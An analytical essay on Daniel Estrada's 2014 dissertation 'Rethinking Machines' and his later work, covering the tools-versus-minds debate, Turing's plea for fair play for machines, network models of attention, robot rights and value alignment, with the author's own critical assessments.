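# Daniel Estrada's "Rethinking Machines": machines as participants, from the 2014 dissertation to robot rights and alignment

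## Tools or minds: the debate the dissertation entered

Daniel Estrada wrote *Rethinking Machines: Artificial Intelligence beyond the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) as his doctoral dissertation in philosophy at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He argues that some machines are participants in social practices, rather than minds or mere tools. The intentions of designers and users do not fully explain what such a machine does.

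Estrada began the project in 2007 and had finished a first draft by January 2014, when *Rethinking Machines part 1* (2014) opened a series of blog posts presenting the argument step by step. The university's repository received the final text on 16 September 2014. Jonathan Waskan directed the research and chaired the committee, which also included Daniel Korman, Steven Wagner and Andrew Arana. Estrada writes in the first post that half of the dissertation interprets Alan Turing, a mathematician and pioneer of computer science, particularly his plea for "fair play for machines", and that the other half attacks a theory about what artifacts are.

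The words "beyond the philosophy of mind" express a complaint about how philosophers had approached artificial intelligence. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers such as Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Daniel Dennett treated it mainly as a question of what a mind is and whether a computer could have one. Estrada thinks the main philosophical problem concerns technology, especially the machines that people live among but nobody would mistake for minds. The post refers readers to the French sociologist Bruno Latour for this approach.

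### Searle's tool and Haugeland's mind

Estrada rejects a choice between tools and minds that appears in Searle's (1980) *Minds, brains, and programs*, a famous article on whether computers can understand anything. What Searle called "weak AI" is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses precisely and testing them. "Strong AI" is the claim that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, which understands things and has other mental states. Searle argued against strong AI but had no objection to weak AI.

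His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, a human reader will say that he did not eat it, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could produce such answers. Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he did not know, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. With practice, he could write answers that looked just like a native speaker's and still understand no Chinese. He concluded that a computer running the program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

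On this view, a computer is a tool, like a car or an adding machine. Searle suggested that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because "our tools are extensions of our purposes" and we naturally describe them in mental terms. He thought an artificial system could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that running a program would never be enough to give it those powers.

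The philosopher John Haugeland was more sympathetic to the idea that computers might think. His essay *Semantic engines* (1981) introduced cognitive science, which treats thought as the manipulation of symbols. He contrasted a robot that IBM engineers might wire and program with a synthetic android that DuPont chemists might brew. He argued that a project counts as AI if its designers specify the product as a computational structure, whatever it is made of. Electronics will then probably be the easiest way to build a working model, and "that's the only relevance of the technology."

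Estrada draws a general principle from this line and calls it the "technological irrelevancy thesis," which holds that once a machine is a mind, it no longer matters that it is an artifact. The post argues that surgeons could replace Estrada's heart and liver with artificial ones without changing Estrada's essential nature. A thinking computer would be an artifact only incidentally, as a person is only incidentally a body of flesh.

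This goes further than Haugeland's sentence. He was comparing semiconductors with protoplasm to make a point about ease of manufacture, and he did not claim there that a machine's makers or purpose would stop mattering. A later passage in the essay supports Estrada better. Haugeland explains there that if cognitive science is right, people and intelligent computers are "merely different manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", which makes a thinker's origins look unimportant. Still, the irrelevancy thesis seems to be more Estrada's reconstruction from the debate than a position Haugeland defended.

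Haugeland also discussed an objection that critics of AI might raise, that a computer's symbols have only borrowed meaning. Like smoke signals, they mean something because people assign them a meaning, whereas a person's thoughts have "original intentionality", or meaning of their own. (Intentionality is the philosopher's word for being about something.) Haugeland doubted that this objection could hold for a robot that acted on its opinions, defended them and revised them in the face of evidence. Philosophers of technology have similarly claimed that an artifact's function is borrowed from people.

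### The dual natures view

In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, Kroes and Meijers (2002) presented a research programme at Delft University of Technology. They distinguished the physical description of the world, in which objects affect one another causally, from the intentional description, in which agents, mostly human beings, represent the world and act in it. They argued that a technical artifact needs both descriptions.

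A screwdriver, one of their examples, shows why. A physicist could list its mass, its shape and the hardness of its steel without mentioning that it is for turning screws. The list also wouldn't show that a screwdriver with a worn tip is a bad one, since an object can perform well or badly only relative to a function. But the intentional description isn't sufficient either. A screwdriver made of wax won't work, whatever its maker intends, because the function needs a physical structure that can carry it out. The screwdriver is therefore a physical structure plus a function that comes from human intentions.

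In 2002 Kroes and Meijers treated the connection between structure and function as an open problem. If functions exist only in the heads of designers and users, it is hard to explain their link to a particular piece of steel, but if they belong to the steel, it is unclear how they relate to anyone's mental states. Kroes and Meijers were firmer about the source of function. In a 2006 passage that Estrada quotes, they wrote that physical objects other than living things acquire a purpose "only in relation to human intentionality." Estrada also quotes Peter McLaughlin's 2001 slogan, "No agent, no purpose, no function," and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's 2006 remark that artifacts have essences that depend on mental activity.

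To say exactly what is wrong with this consensus, *Rethinking Machines part 1* defines three words:

- An *artifact* is any product of human construction, including art, waste and atmospheric carbon.
- A *machine* is any artifact that has a function. Cars, hammers and bridges are all machines.
- A *tool* is a machine whose function depends on human mental activity.

The definition of "artifact" is unusually wide. *Produced to Use*, a 2009 article on the nature of artifacts, quotes a narrower encyclopaedia definition, an object "produced to design by skilled action", which would leave out exhaust fumes. The difference doesn't affect the dispute, because defenders of the dual natures view can agree that some human products have no function.

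The dispute is about whether any machines are not tools. On the dual natures view, every machine must be a tool. An artifact has a function only because of some connection to a human mind, and machines are artifacts with functions, so every machine's function depends on a human mind, which makes it a tool by Estrada's definition. This applies to bridges and computers as much as to hammers. To refute the argument, Estrada needs a machine whose function does not depend on a human mind in the required way, and proposes "machine participants" as the counterexample. In the post, Estrada divides the possible forms of dependence into two, dependence on the intentions of a machine's designers and on those of its users, and promises to show that neither is adequate.

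### The problem of an artifact that becomes a mind

Before offering any counterexample, Estrada raises a difficulty about thinking machines. Suppose engineers build a computer that really thinks. On the dual natures view, it is a tool because it is an artifact with a function, and it depends on human minds by nature. But according to the technological irrelevancy thesis, a thinking computer is essentially a mind and only incidentally an artifact. Its nature would have to change from something essentially dependent on other minds to something that is essentially a mind itself. Estrada objects that the dual natures view gives no indication of how or why this could happen.

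Defenders can draw a good reply from Kroes and Meijers, who wrote in 2002 of two "conceptualizations" and applied the intentional one to persons, armies and banks as well as to screwdrivers. There is no obvious reason it can't apply to the same object twice. A thinking computer built to run a railway would have a function given by its engineers and also thoughts of its own. Employees are in much the same position, since other people devised their jobs but not their minds. On this account, the computer's nature doesn't change when it starts to think; one more description becomes true of it. Haugeland's essay helps the defenders, since he insisted that a single physical object can be many different machines at once, at different levels of description, and that none of them is what it "really" is. A defender can then reject the irrelevancy thesis outright and hold that a mind with makers and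 a purpose is still an artifact.

The success of this reply depends on how seriously one takes the word "nature". If a dual nature is just the need for two kinds of description, Estrada's difficulty mostly disappears. It is harder to avoid for someone who, like Baker, makes dependence on minds part of the essence of artifacts. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) argued that being a telephone is a property that things in the world really have, and that the standards by which a telephone can malfunction are also part of reality, not just of our concepts. A philosopher who holds both views owes some account of what an artifact essentially is after it begins to think. Kroes's later book on engineering design, *Technical Artefacts*, describes artifacts as hybrid objects that combine physical and intentional features, which fits either reading.

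Baker could also avoid the problem by denying that a computer could become an agent. *Machine Intentions*, an essay written partly in her honour, summarizes an argument she published in 1981. In it, she claimed that a thing must intend something in order to act, and that only a being with a first-person point of view can intend anything. She held that a machine cannot acquire that point of view, however many third-person facts about the world it is given. If she was right, the problem may never arise. But a theory of hammers and bridges would then rest on a disputed claim about the first person. In the abstract of *Rethinking Machines*, Estrada objects to making the philosophy of technology depend entirely on a theory of mind in this way.

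A smaller repair would be to drop the word "human". McLaughlin's slogan requires only an agent, so if a thinking computer designed a machine, that machine could get its function from the computer's purposes. This keeps the link between function and minds but gives up the claim that every machine is a tool in Estrada's sense.

The difficulty about thinking machines is best read as a reason to suspect that the theory is incomplete. Estrada does not present it as a refutation, and says in the post that a convincing case will take much more careful work. Most of that work concerns machine participants, which need not think at all, so none of these replies about thinking machines rules them out.

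### Turing's game and value alignment

Turing is usually cited in the debate as the inventor of a test for whether a machine has become a mind rather than a tool. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, his 1950 paper called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless" to deserve discussion and replaced it with the question whether a digital computer could do well in what he called the imitation game. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it, an interrogator holds text conversations with a human and with a computer pretending to be human, and tries to identify the computer. On the usual reading, a computer that misleads interrogators often enough has met a benchmark for human-level intelligence.

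Many philosophers reject the benchmark. Searle's man in the room would pass a Chinese version of the test without understanding a word, and Searle intended the example partly as a criticism of Turing. Language models, programs that learn to produce text from statistical patterns in existing text, can now pass the test. Jones and Bergen ran it with them as a randomised experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). *Who are you?* (2026) reports that participants judged one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to be human in 73% of games when its prompt gave it a persona. In earlier trials of the three-party test, interrogators had detected older models more than 90% of the time. The result does not answer Searle, because he assumes perfect imitation from the start.

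Much of today's research on AI ethics and safety aims instead at "value alignment", the project of making AI systems act in accordance with human values and interests. In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, Estrada (2018) contrasts this project with attempts to derive right action from first principles, and describes it as the presumably simpler task of designing systems that conform to the values people already have. Many alignment researchers want guarantees that systems will conform, because they think even a small, innocent-looking mismatch could grow into a serious threat to human safety.

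For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the system is a mind. Estrada's example is the paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. It could endanger everyone even if it were a pure automaton, and a machine could be well aligned without being a moral agent. Researchers also disagree about how much alignment is possible. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), which is about autonomous robots that keep learning after their designers have finished with them, argues that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Since some failures will keep occurring, the paper proposes that designers work out the conditions under which society could accept them.

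## The 2014 argument: some machines are participants

Estrada argues for machine participants by elimination, trying to rule out the two kinds of dependence in *Rethinking Machines part 1*, on a machine's designers and on its users. The two can come apart, as when someone holds a door open with a flat iron. The argument then goes:

1. If a machine is a tool, its function comes from what its designers or its users have in mind.
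2. Some machines have functions that neither designers' nor users' intentions can explain.
3. Therefore, some machines are not tools.

A reader can piece together Estrada's support for this claim from the dissertation's abstract, blog posts from 2013 and 2014, and a 2018 paper in which he returns to Turing. He makes the stronger version of the claim in the January 2014 post, where he says that no dependence on any human mind can explain a participant's function. In the abstract, he denies only that design and use "exhaustively" describe what technological artifacts do.

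A child's manners depend on the parents, but the parents' intentions don't fully explain them. If a machine's function is like that, it goes beyond what anyone intended but still depends on human minds, so the machine is still a tool by Estrada's own definition. Kroes and Meijers could accept any number of such cases. To refute the dual natures view, Estrada needs the stronger claim that some machines' functions don't depend on human minds, which is much harder to establish.

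Function may also have sources other than design and use. A banknote has value because a whole community expects people to accept it, whatever the printer or any one shopper intends. Estrada describes participants as contributing to social practices, and those practices consist largely of people with expectations. A critic could say that a participant's function depends on these people collectively.

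### Lady Lovelace's objection

The view that design explains everything a machine does is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she cautioned against exaggerating its powers. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered her remark as an objection to the idea that machines can think.

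Estrada discusses Lovelace's objection in *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* (2013), a chapter he posted on the blog in October 2013. He breaks it into three steps: machines can do only what people order them to do, so their performances derive entirely from human orders, and therefore no machine is autonomous. Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", but her denial that the engine could anticipate any analytical truths supports that reading.

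Estrada thinks this scepticism differs from Searle's because Lovelace doesn't name any mental ability that machines must lack. If understanding a sentence consists of causal interactions among neurons, she can agree that engineers might reproduce those interactions in a computer, but she would add that the computer owes its understanding to the engineers. Her objection therefore applies to all technology, and Estrada treats it as a version of the theory that artifacts depend on minds by nature. No technical advance could refute it, since every new machine would be another artifact.

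The chapter discusses military robots. Estrada cites US Department of Defense figures according to which, by October 2008, unmanned aircraft had flown more than 500,000 hours and ground vehicles had carried out more than 30,000 missions in support of troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Official reports described such machines as "autonomous" without much explanation. If Lovelace is right, these machines raise no new ethical or legal problem, because the designer or operator is responsible, as with any other tool. Estrada grants that this position is clear and simple.

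One of Turing's two replies to Lovelace was that machines often surprised him. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* calls it peculiar that Turing turned Lovelace's point about originating something into one about surprise. Lovelace herself had expected surprises. *Ada Lovelace and first computer program* (2018) quotes her suggestion that people might invent arbitrary mathematical laws, set the engine to work on them and obtain results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". Estrada also thinks readers miss the force of Lovelace's objection when they treat it as a question of what people can know or predict.

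Turing's other reply was to propose a machine with a childlike mind that people would teach. Estrada takes this as an argument against the idea that artifacts by nature depend on minds, and thinks later work on machine learning is consistent with it. The argument seems to be that a machine's behaviour can't come entirely from orders, because some of it comes from interactions with people who never gave the machine an order. The book chapter *Lady Lovelace Was Wrong* makes the related point that current learning machines can do things people can neither do nor understand.

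This is a good answer to the claim that every performance derives from an order, but it doesn't yet show that machines are participants. Engineers who train a program to translate can't foresee its sentences, but they decided that it should translate, and its function may still come from that decision. *What got lost in translation* also distinguishes operational from creative autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division can do it unaided, which is operational autonomy, but has not originated anything. A learning machine might also have only operational autonomy. That may be enough for Estrada's argument, since a clerk who only does long division still takes part in the work of an office.

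### Use and the extended mind

The other half of the argument concerns use, which Estrada connects in the abstract to recent philosophy of mind, where technology "extends" the mind through the design of artifacts and the purposive use of instruments. The best-known statement of this idea is a 1998 article by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of what other people would remember. As *On Tools and the Extended Mind* explains, they argued that the notebook does the job of Otto's memory and is therefore part of his cognitive system, not merely a tool he uses.

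By Estrada's definitions, though, the notebook is a tool, because it has its function only through Otto's mental activity. *On Tools and the Extended Mind* calls the notebook "a participant" in thought, but Estrada uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a machine that is independent and belongs to a practice alongside the people in it, rather than to someone's mind. Estrada denies that a theory of mind is enough to explain technology, as it would be if every machine were like the notebook.

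The idea of the extended mind doesn't fit some machines very well. A phone that stores one person's appointments is much like Otto's notebook. But a program that ranks search results for millions of people is hard to assign to any one of their minds, and most of them don't know how it ranks the results. Still, each person uses it to find something. To show that use fails to explain the program's function, Estrada would have to identify something it does in a practice beyond what its users want from it.

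### A test case

The following example is not Estrada's. A company releases a navigation app that gives each driver the quickest route. In one town, the app happens to divide the evening traffic between two bridges. The bus company plans its timetable around the clear roads, and the fire service moves its station next to one of the bridges. Nobody in town knows that the app is keeping the roads clear. Then an update saves the average driver a minute by sending most cars over the bridge beside the fire station, and the fire engines get stuck.

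The company's engineers can truthfully say that the app works better than before, and the drivers would agree. But the app no longer divides the traffic, which the buses and fire engines relied on it to do. Nobody had designed the app or used it for that purpose.

A defender of the dual natures view will reply that people gave the app one function, finding quick routes, and that dividing the traffic was a side effect. A house may shelter the neighbour's roses from the wind, but that isn't what the house is for. If the townspeople find out about the app and ask the company to restore the old routes, dividing traffic becomes one of its functions because of human intentions.

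To answer this, Estrada needs a way to tell functions from side effects without mentioning intentions, and biology may offer one. In *Gaming the Attention Economy*, Estrada and Lawhead (2013) point out that bees gathering food for the hive also solve the problem of pollination for flowers. Nobody planned this arrangement, which came about through millions of years of mutual adaptation and helps explain why bees and flowers still exist. The app's effect on traffic would resemble pollination if the clear roads kept drivers using the app and the town kept adapting to those roads.

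I think the defender refutes the stronger claim. The app runs only because drivers want to get home and a company wants customers, so its role in the town depends on human minds. But the weaker claim still holds, because someone who knew everything the engineers and drivers had in mind still couldn't explain what the app was doing for the fire service.

### Turing's plea for fair play

Estrada's other source of support is Turing, who lectured on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early computer design, to the London Mathematical Society in 1947. Near the end, he considered an argument that a machine could not be intelligent. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort every formula correctly into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. But a mathematician, according to the argument, would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a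 decision eventually.

Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Engineers could have it sometimes give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people forgive them and let them try again, but "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that a machine can't be intelligent if people expect it to be infallible.

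He then extended the plea to education. Mathematicians train for years, he argued, so it is unreasonable to expect a machine to work everything out alone. People must let the machine interact with them so that it can "adapt itself to their standards". He thought chess might suit this because an opponent's moves provide the interaction.

Estrada, who quoted the whole passage in 2018 because scholars so often overlook it, reads it as a complaint that people hold machines to a harsher standard than humans at the same task. The complaint doesn't imply that the machine can think. A teacher who marks one pupil more severely than the rest is unfair even if that pupil deserves to fail.

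This seems a fair account of the 1947 lecture, though Estrada is less exact about the mathematics. He says the critic appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the result in the passage, that no machine can separate provable from unprovable formulae, is closer to what Turing proved in the 1930s.

Reading the imitation game in the same way is a bigger step. Estrada acknowledges that the phrase "fair play for machines" does not appear in the 1950 paper that introduced the game, and suggests that Turing may have worried about confusing a popular audience, but this is a guess. The better evidence for this reading is that the paper's section on learning machines repeats several ideas from the lecture, including teaching a machine through games such as chess.

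### The reply to Chomsky

Estrada had argued for this reading earlier, in *Fair play for machines* (2013), a reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky. In an interview, Chomsky had cited Turing's dismissal of the question whether machines can think. Estrada thought Chomsky was using Turing to argue against artificial intelligence, and called this deliberately misleading. He thought Turing cared a great deal about thinking machines and dismissed the question only because people's prejudices and confused metaphysics about "thinking" and "machines" made it useless.

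Estrada's evidence includes the parlour game from which Turing started, in which players guess someone's gender from written answers. On the standard reading of the Turing test, a machine is intelligent if it acts as an intelligent human would. The same reading of the parlour game would imply that anything that acts like a man is a man, and Estrada doubts that Turing believed this. Players fall back on broad stereotypes, and Estrada thinks the game amuses them because it exposes those stereotypes.

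Estrada thinks Turing chose a text-only format because an interrogator who could see the computer would probably be more sceptical of its answers than they deserve. Turing's replies to objections show the same concern. He answered the claim that God gave souls to humans but not to machines by asking why God could not give a machine one. He answered the claim that machines lack consciousness by saying that people credit one another with it based on what they say. In both cases, as Estrada reads him, Turing does not dispute the critic's standard but asks the critic to apply it equally to humans and machines.

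I find the filter convincing as an account of the format, but Estrada also says that Turing was a constructivist, who thought only society's shared biases settle who counts as intelligent. This is hard to reconcile with the opening of the 1950 paper, where Turing says that looking for the answer in the common use of words would be like taking a Gallup poll, which he calls absurd. Estrada is also hard on Chomsky, but a commenter on the post explained that Chomsky took the question to be one of decision rather than fact, like whether an airplane "flies". Turing's prediction that people would come to speak freely of thinking machines, which Estrada cites against Chomsky, fits that interpretation quite well.

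The post applies fair play to Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champion Ken Jennings at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Estrada argues that everyone considers Jennings intelligent because of his success at the game, so people should consider Watson intelligent too. But people who watch Jennings win also infer that he can hold a conversation, learn a new job and find his way home, because humans who know that much usually can. Watson's win was poor evidence that it could do any of these things. A judge could ask what each player's success shows about their other abilities and reach different verdicts without a double standard.

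*Fair play for machines* also links Turing to the idea of participation. Estrada writes that Turing was concerned with machines as "social participants in the games we humans play", and that machines already fill roles for which a human would deserve respect, recognition and a salary. Turing's texts support the claim about games better than the claim about recognition. Turing asked people to judge machines fairly at chess and mathematics, and one can do that without regarding a chess program as a member of the community of players.

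### From universal computers to thinking machines

Estrada thinks Turing didn't need the imitation game to show that machines could think, because Turing already had another argument for it. In 2018 Estrada credited this interpretation to the dissertation and stated the argument as a syllogism: brains are machines, and they think; digital computers can "perform the work of any other machine"; therefore, digital computers can think. He calls it "both valid and sound", meaning that the conclusion follows and the premises are true.

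In *Rethinking Machines part 1*, a machine is an artifact with a function, but nobody constructed the brain. The premise about the brain must therefore use "machine" in a different sense, to mean a physical system that works by regular causes. Many philosophers and scientists accept that the brain is a machine in this sense.

The premise about computers is more doubtful. In the 1930s Turing proved that one universal machine can carry out any computation that any other machine of his abstract type can. He did not prove that it can do the work of every physical mechanism, and he acknowledged that a computer will not replace a bulldozer. So the syllogism also requires that a computer can compute whatever the brain does when it thinks. That may well be true, but it is a claim about brains that no theorem about computers establishes.

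Even then, "perform the work" could mean two things. If it means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, Searle could accept the premise and reject the conclusion, since the man in his Chinese room produces all the right answers. If it means doing everything the brain does, including thinking, the argument is valid but the premise assumes what Searle denies. Estrada's syllogism summarizes well why Turing was optimistic, but calling it sound means taking a side in the dispute with Searle.

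Estrada has a stronger case against critics who argue from mathematical limits. They reason that machines can't do some things, and conclude that humans can do things machines can't. This doesn't follow, because humans may have the same limits. Turing pointed out in 1950 that nobody had proved the human intellect free of them.

If the syllogism fails, Estrada can no longer explain why Turing wanted fair play by saying that humans and computers are not essentially different. The idea of a participant is unaffected, because a machine need not think to be one.

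### Networks in place of minds

In the abstract, Estrada proposes studying machines with network theory instead of theories of mind. Network theory treats people and machines as parts of one complex system and studies the connections between them. He expects this approach to suggest new methods for "designing, managing, and maintaining" large systems that are partly social and partly technical.

An early version appears in *The Attention Economy* (2012), a series of posts in which Estrada models how attention flows. He starts from a Twitter study by Weng and colleagues that treated users as points in a network and assigned probabilities to whether they would pass on a message. The model could not predict what any one person would do, but it described how messages spread through the whole network. Estrada compares this to climate science, which can predict prevailing conditions in a region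 without predicting individual raindrops.

To go beyond Twitter, he imagines that everyone wears a box on the forehead that fires ten invisible marbles a second at whatever the wearer is looking at. Every object absorbs and counts the marbles that hit it. Nobody can save marbles, but a person who attracts attention fires faster for a while, say eleven a second when ten people are looking at something that person made. The extra marbles land on whatever that person looks at, so people who attract attention gain influence over where attention goes next. Estrada hoped that models of this kind would eventually guide the distribution of labour and resources, with little need for money or central political institutions.

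Estrada and Lawhead turned the idea into a design for a game, *Swarm!*, which they were developing for Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles. They modelled it on ant colonies, where the queen gives no orders and complicated behaviour results from ants reacting to one another and to scent trails. Players would leave fading trails on a shared map just by going about their day. The map could then solve problems nobody had set out to solve. For example, travellers who needed an electrical socket at an airport could look where trails cluster near the walls.

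They contrast this with Ingress, a game whose designers chose the important locations in advance. Ingress players' movements mostly reflect those choices, whereas the *Swarm!* map would reflect what people already do. This is the closest Estrada comes in these texts to describing a function that arises from a practice rather than a plan. But the 2013 paper describes a game still in development and reports no results from players. Its claim that people who try to gain an unfair advantage in an attention economy would end up helping everyone is a hope, and people who buy followers or fake reviews are an obvious problem for it.

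The network approach is also less independent of minds than the abstract suggests. In the marble model, only people fire marbles, and Estrada says that he produces attention "simply in virtue of being conscious". Machines can absorb attention but can't produce it. *Gaming the Attention Economy* goes a little further and describes objects that respond to the people and objects around them, such as a television that mutes itself when the telephone rings and pauses when the viewer leaves the room. The television looks more like a participant because it acts without anyone operating it, but it still does so because its designers wanted it to.

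## 2017 and 2018: from fair play to robot rights and alignment

In 2017 Estrada began to argue that machine participants have a moral claim on people. He made the case in the first episode of an online video series on the philosophy of technology. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who writes about minds and moral status, reconstructed it on his blog in two steps:

1. Some robots already take part in society and have a settled place in it.
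2. Anything with such a place deserves respect and substantial protection, whether or not it has feelings.

Most defenders of robot rights think robots will deserve rights only once they have minds something like those of people or other animals. Estrada was talking about robots that already existed, some of them very simple. Schwitzgebel liked that the argument doesn't require a robot to be conscious, and perhaps doesn't require any cognition at all.

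One of Schwitzgebel's examples was hitchBOT, a robot built in 2013 as a social experiment. It had a childlike character, could make programmed conversation and travelled by hitchhiking. It crossed Canada this way, but pranksters destroyed it in Philadelphia during an attempt to repeat the feat in the United States. Schwitzgebel thought this harmed its creators and the people who had followed its journey and cheered it on.

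Estrada had compared robots to corpses and teddy bears, which people feel they should not abuse although neither can suffer. Schwitzgebel pointed out that one can explain these feelings without giving the objects rights. The dead person or the family may have the right, and cruelty to a teddy bear may be bad because of what it reveals about the abuser or does to the child who owns it. Flags and historic buildings also matter to people other than their owners. A robot differs from all of these because it acts, at least in the thin sense that people can reasonably treat it as having goals. Schwitzgebel wasn't sure that this difference justified the word "rights". He was inclined to think that any rights today's robots deserve come from people, as a flag's would, and that Estrada needed a further argument to show otherwise.

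An anonymous reader objected more bluntly that a light timer acts too, and that robots are property, so the law already protected hitchBOT as it protects a parked car. (The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has defended a similar view in much more detail.) Estrada replied that some machines deserve consideration because of their social role, but that he was not claiming rights for all machines, or for circuits as such. He would call a thermostat a social agent in the right setting, but he doubted that it did anything that required protection. He thought delivery robots were different, and noted that, the day after he published the video, San Francisco had threatened to ban them.

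This answers the point about the light timer, but the point about property is harder to answer. Property law protected hitchBOT from vandals, but it would have allowed the creators to smash the robot halfway across Canada. On the social-role defence, that would have been wrong. Many countries forbid owners to demolish historic buildings, so the idea isn't absurd. But the drivers and followers would be the ones with a complaint, which is what Schwitzgebel meant by derived rights.

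Estrada stressed that social roles are extrinsic, meaning they consist of a thing's relations to others and not of anything inside it. A judge's powers are also extrinsic, yet they belong to the judge. But a judge can use or resign those powers, and anyone who usurps them wrongs the judge. It is hard to say what would wrong hitchBOT itself and not just its friends.

### Alignment as a demand on people

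The following year, Estrada brought robot rights into value alignment research in a paper for an AI ethics conference. He writes that most of this research is about how to keep a machine within the bounds of acceptable human behaviour. Estrada returns to Turing's 1947 remark that machines need contact with people, and takes it to mean that alignment also restricts how people judge and treat machines. He calls this "a surprising inversion" of the usual approach.

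Turing's remark supports only part of this. An apprentice surgeon can't learn without patients, but that doesn't give the apprentice a right to operate. The hospital decides when contact is safe for the patients. Developers also give language models an enormous amount of contact with human standards by training them on human writing and on people's ratings of their answers, and they can do so without thinking of this contact as a privilege they owe the model. The demand has more force for machines that learn in public places, where strangers have to put up with them.

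### The Fair Play Turing Test

Estrada calls a machine "behaviorally aligned" if no one can distinguish its behaviour from a human's. In 2000, Colin Allen and two colleagues had proposed a similar standard for moral behaviour, the Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if it is indistinguishable from a human in a conversation about moral actions. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz later objected that imitation can't be the basis of real moral agency. Estrada answers that researchers who only want aligned machines don't need moral agents, so the test may still be useful to them.

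He prefers the Fair Play Turing Test, however, which a machine passes when it meets the standards people use to judge a human at the same task. Suppose a client hires a translator for one contract and uses a program for another. The program passes an imitation test if a reader can't tell which translation it produced. To pass the Fair Play Turing Test, its translation has to be accurate enough that the client would have accepted it from the translator, even if its odd style makes it obvious that a program wrote it.

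A machine can therefore fail because it does the task badly or because the judges refuse to apply the human standard to it. Estrada is mainly interested in the judges. He thinks, for example, that hostile interrogation is unfair, because an intelligent human wouldn't hold up well under it either. He also thinks that a judge who suspects a machine of "mere imitation" may be changing the standard, since people seldom suspect one another of it.

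The complaint about hostility is right about public demonstrations in which a sceptic tries to trip up a chatbot, but not about an experiment in which a human answers the same hostile questions. People also suspect one another of imitation when the stakes are high, which is why hospitals check a surgeon's certificates. But it would be unfair to keep suspecting a machine that had supplied every kind of evidence a careful employer could want from a human.

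### Delivery robots and agency law

In 2017 San Francisco's lawmakers restricted delivery robots on the city's sidewalks, citing safety and the priority of pedestrians. Estrada thinks this raised the question of whether the robots have a right to use public space, which people can discuss without a theory of personhood. He also says that crowds often bully service robots, and that protecting the robots seems necessary even if they are far from being persons.

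Estrada rejects a comparison with service animals because animals can suffer, and because they help people with disabilities reach places that would otherwise be closed to them, whereas delivery robots help technology companies serve their customers. He prefers to compare the robots to legal agents, following a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. A legal agent, such as a lawyer or accountant, acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal, and has a duty to serve the principal's interests. The agent's right to operate depends on how faithfully the agent can represent the principal and on what the role involves.

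This approach focuses on roles. Estrada asks what a social media bot that campaigns for a candidate should be allowed to say, and calls this a question of social policy, not engineering. Existing campaign law would cover the bot because it acts for whoever operates it.

The sidewalk case fits less well. An agent gets authority from a principal, but a company can't authorise its agents to go where it has no right to send them. A human courier may walk on the sidewalk as a member of the public, whether or not they are a company's agent. Fair play also requires comparing the robot with a human doing the same task, and it isn't obvious which human to choose. A courier with a shoulder bag takes up little room, but one who pushed a loaded cart past wheelchair users all day might well face restrictions. If the city would restrict the cart, it can restrict the robot without a double standard.

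Estrada himself raises the more serious worry that role-dependent rights could create a lower class of beings with partial rights. He compares this to the "3/5th compromise", the clause in the US Constitution that counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in Congress. He also acknowledges that agency law grew out of the law of slavery and indentured servitude. He answers that serving a principal doesn't prevent anyone from having full legal standing, since lawyers keep theirs while working for clients. Being a principal is another role with its own standards, and a robot could come to meet them. It might first be a principal for other robots, perhaps as their manager, and eventually for itself.

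Lawyers, though, had standing before they had clients, and did not get it from their role. And a robot that manages other robots for a delivery company still works for the company. The last step is difficult because a principal needs interests for the agent to serve. If those interests must be the robot's own, the argument requires an account of what is good or bad for a robot, and the social-role defence was attractive because it did not need one. Estrada could reply that corporations are principals and have no minds. They are a good precedent for legal standing, but the law can usually trace a corporation's interests to its shareholders or members, or to a purpose its founders wrote down.

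Agency law also fits poorly with the dissertation's distinction between tools and participants. A robot that delivers parcels for a company is a tool in Estrada's sense because its function depends on the company wanting parcels delivered. Calling it an agent makes that dependence more explicit. A human agent may go beyond the principal's intentions. An accountant who refuses to hide a client's income from the tax office, for example, is following the standards of the profession. If a robot had to follow such standards, its principal's intentions could not fully explain its work. That would be enough to support the weaker claim that there is more to what a machine does than its design and use. But people write professional standards too, so only a robot that was its own principal would clearly fall outside the definition of a tool. In 2018 such a robot was a distant prospect.

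### A first test: Waymo and the freeway ban

Estrada mentions driverless cars as a case where people might reasonably demand more of a machine than of a human. He says this would violate fair play, but a violation isn't necessarily unethical and may not need correcting. A violation is useful because it shows that several standards exist for one task. He wrote this when there was little evidence about how driverless cars compare with human drivers. The application to the events of 2026 that follows is not his.

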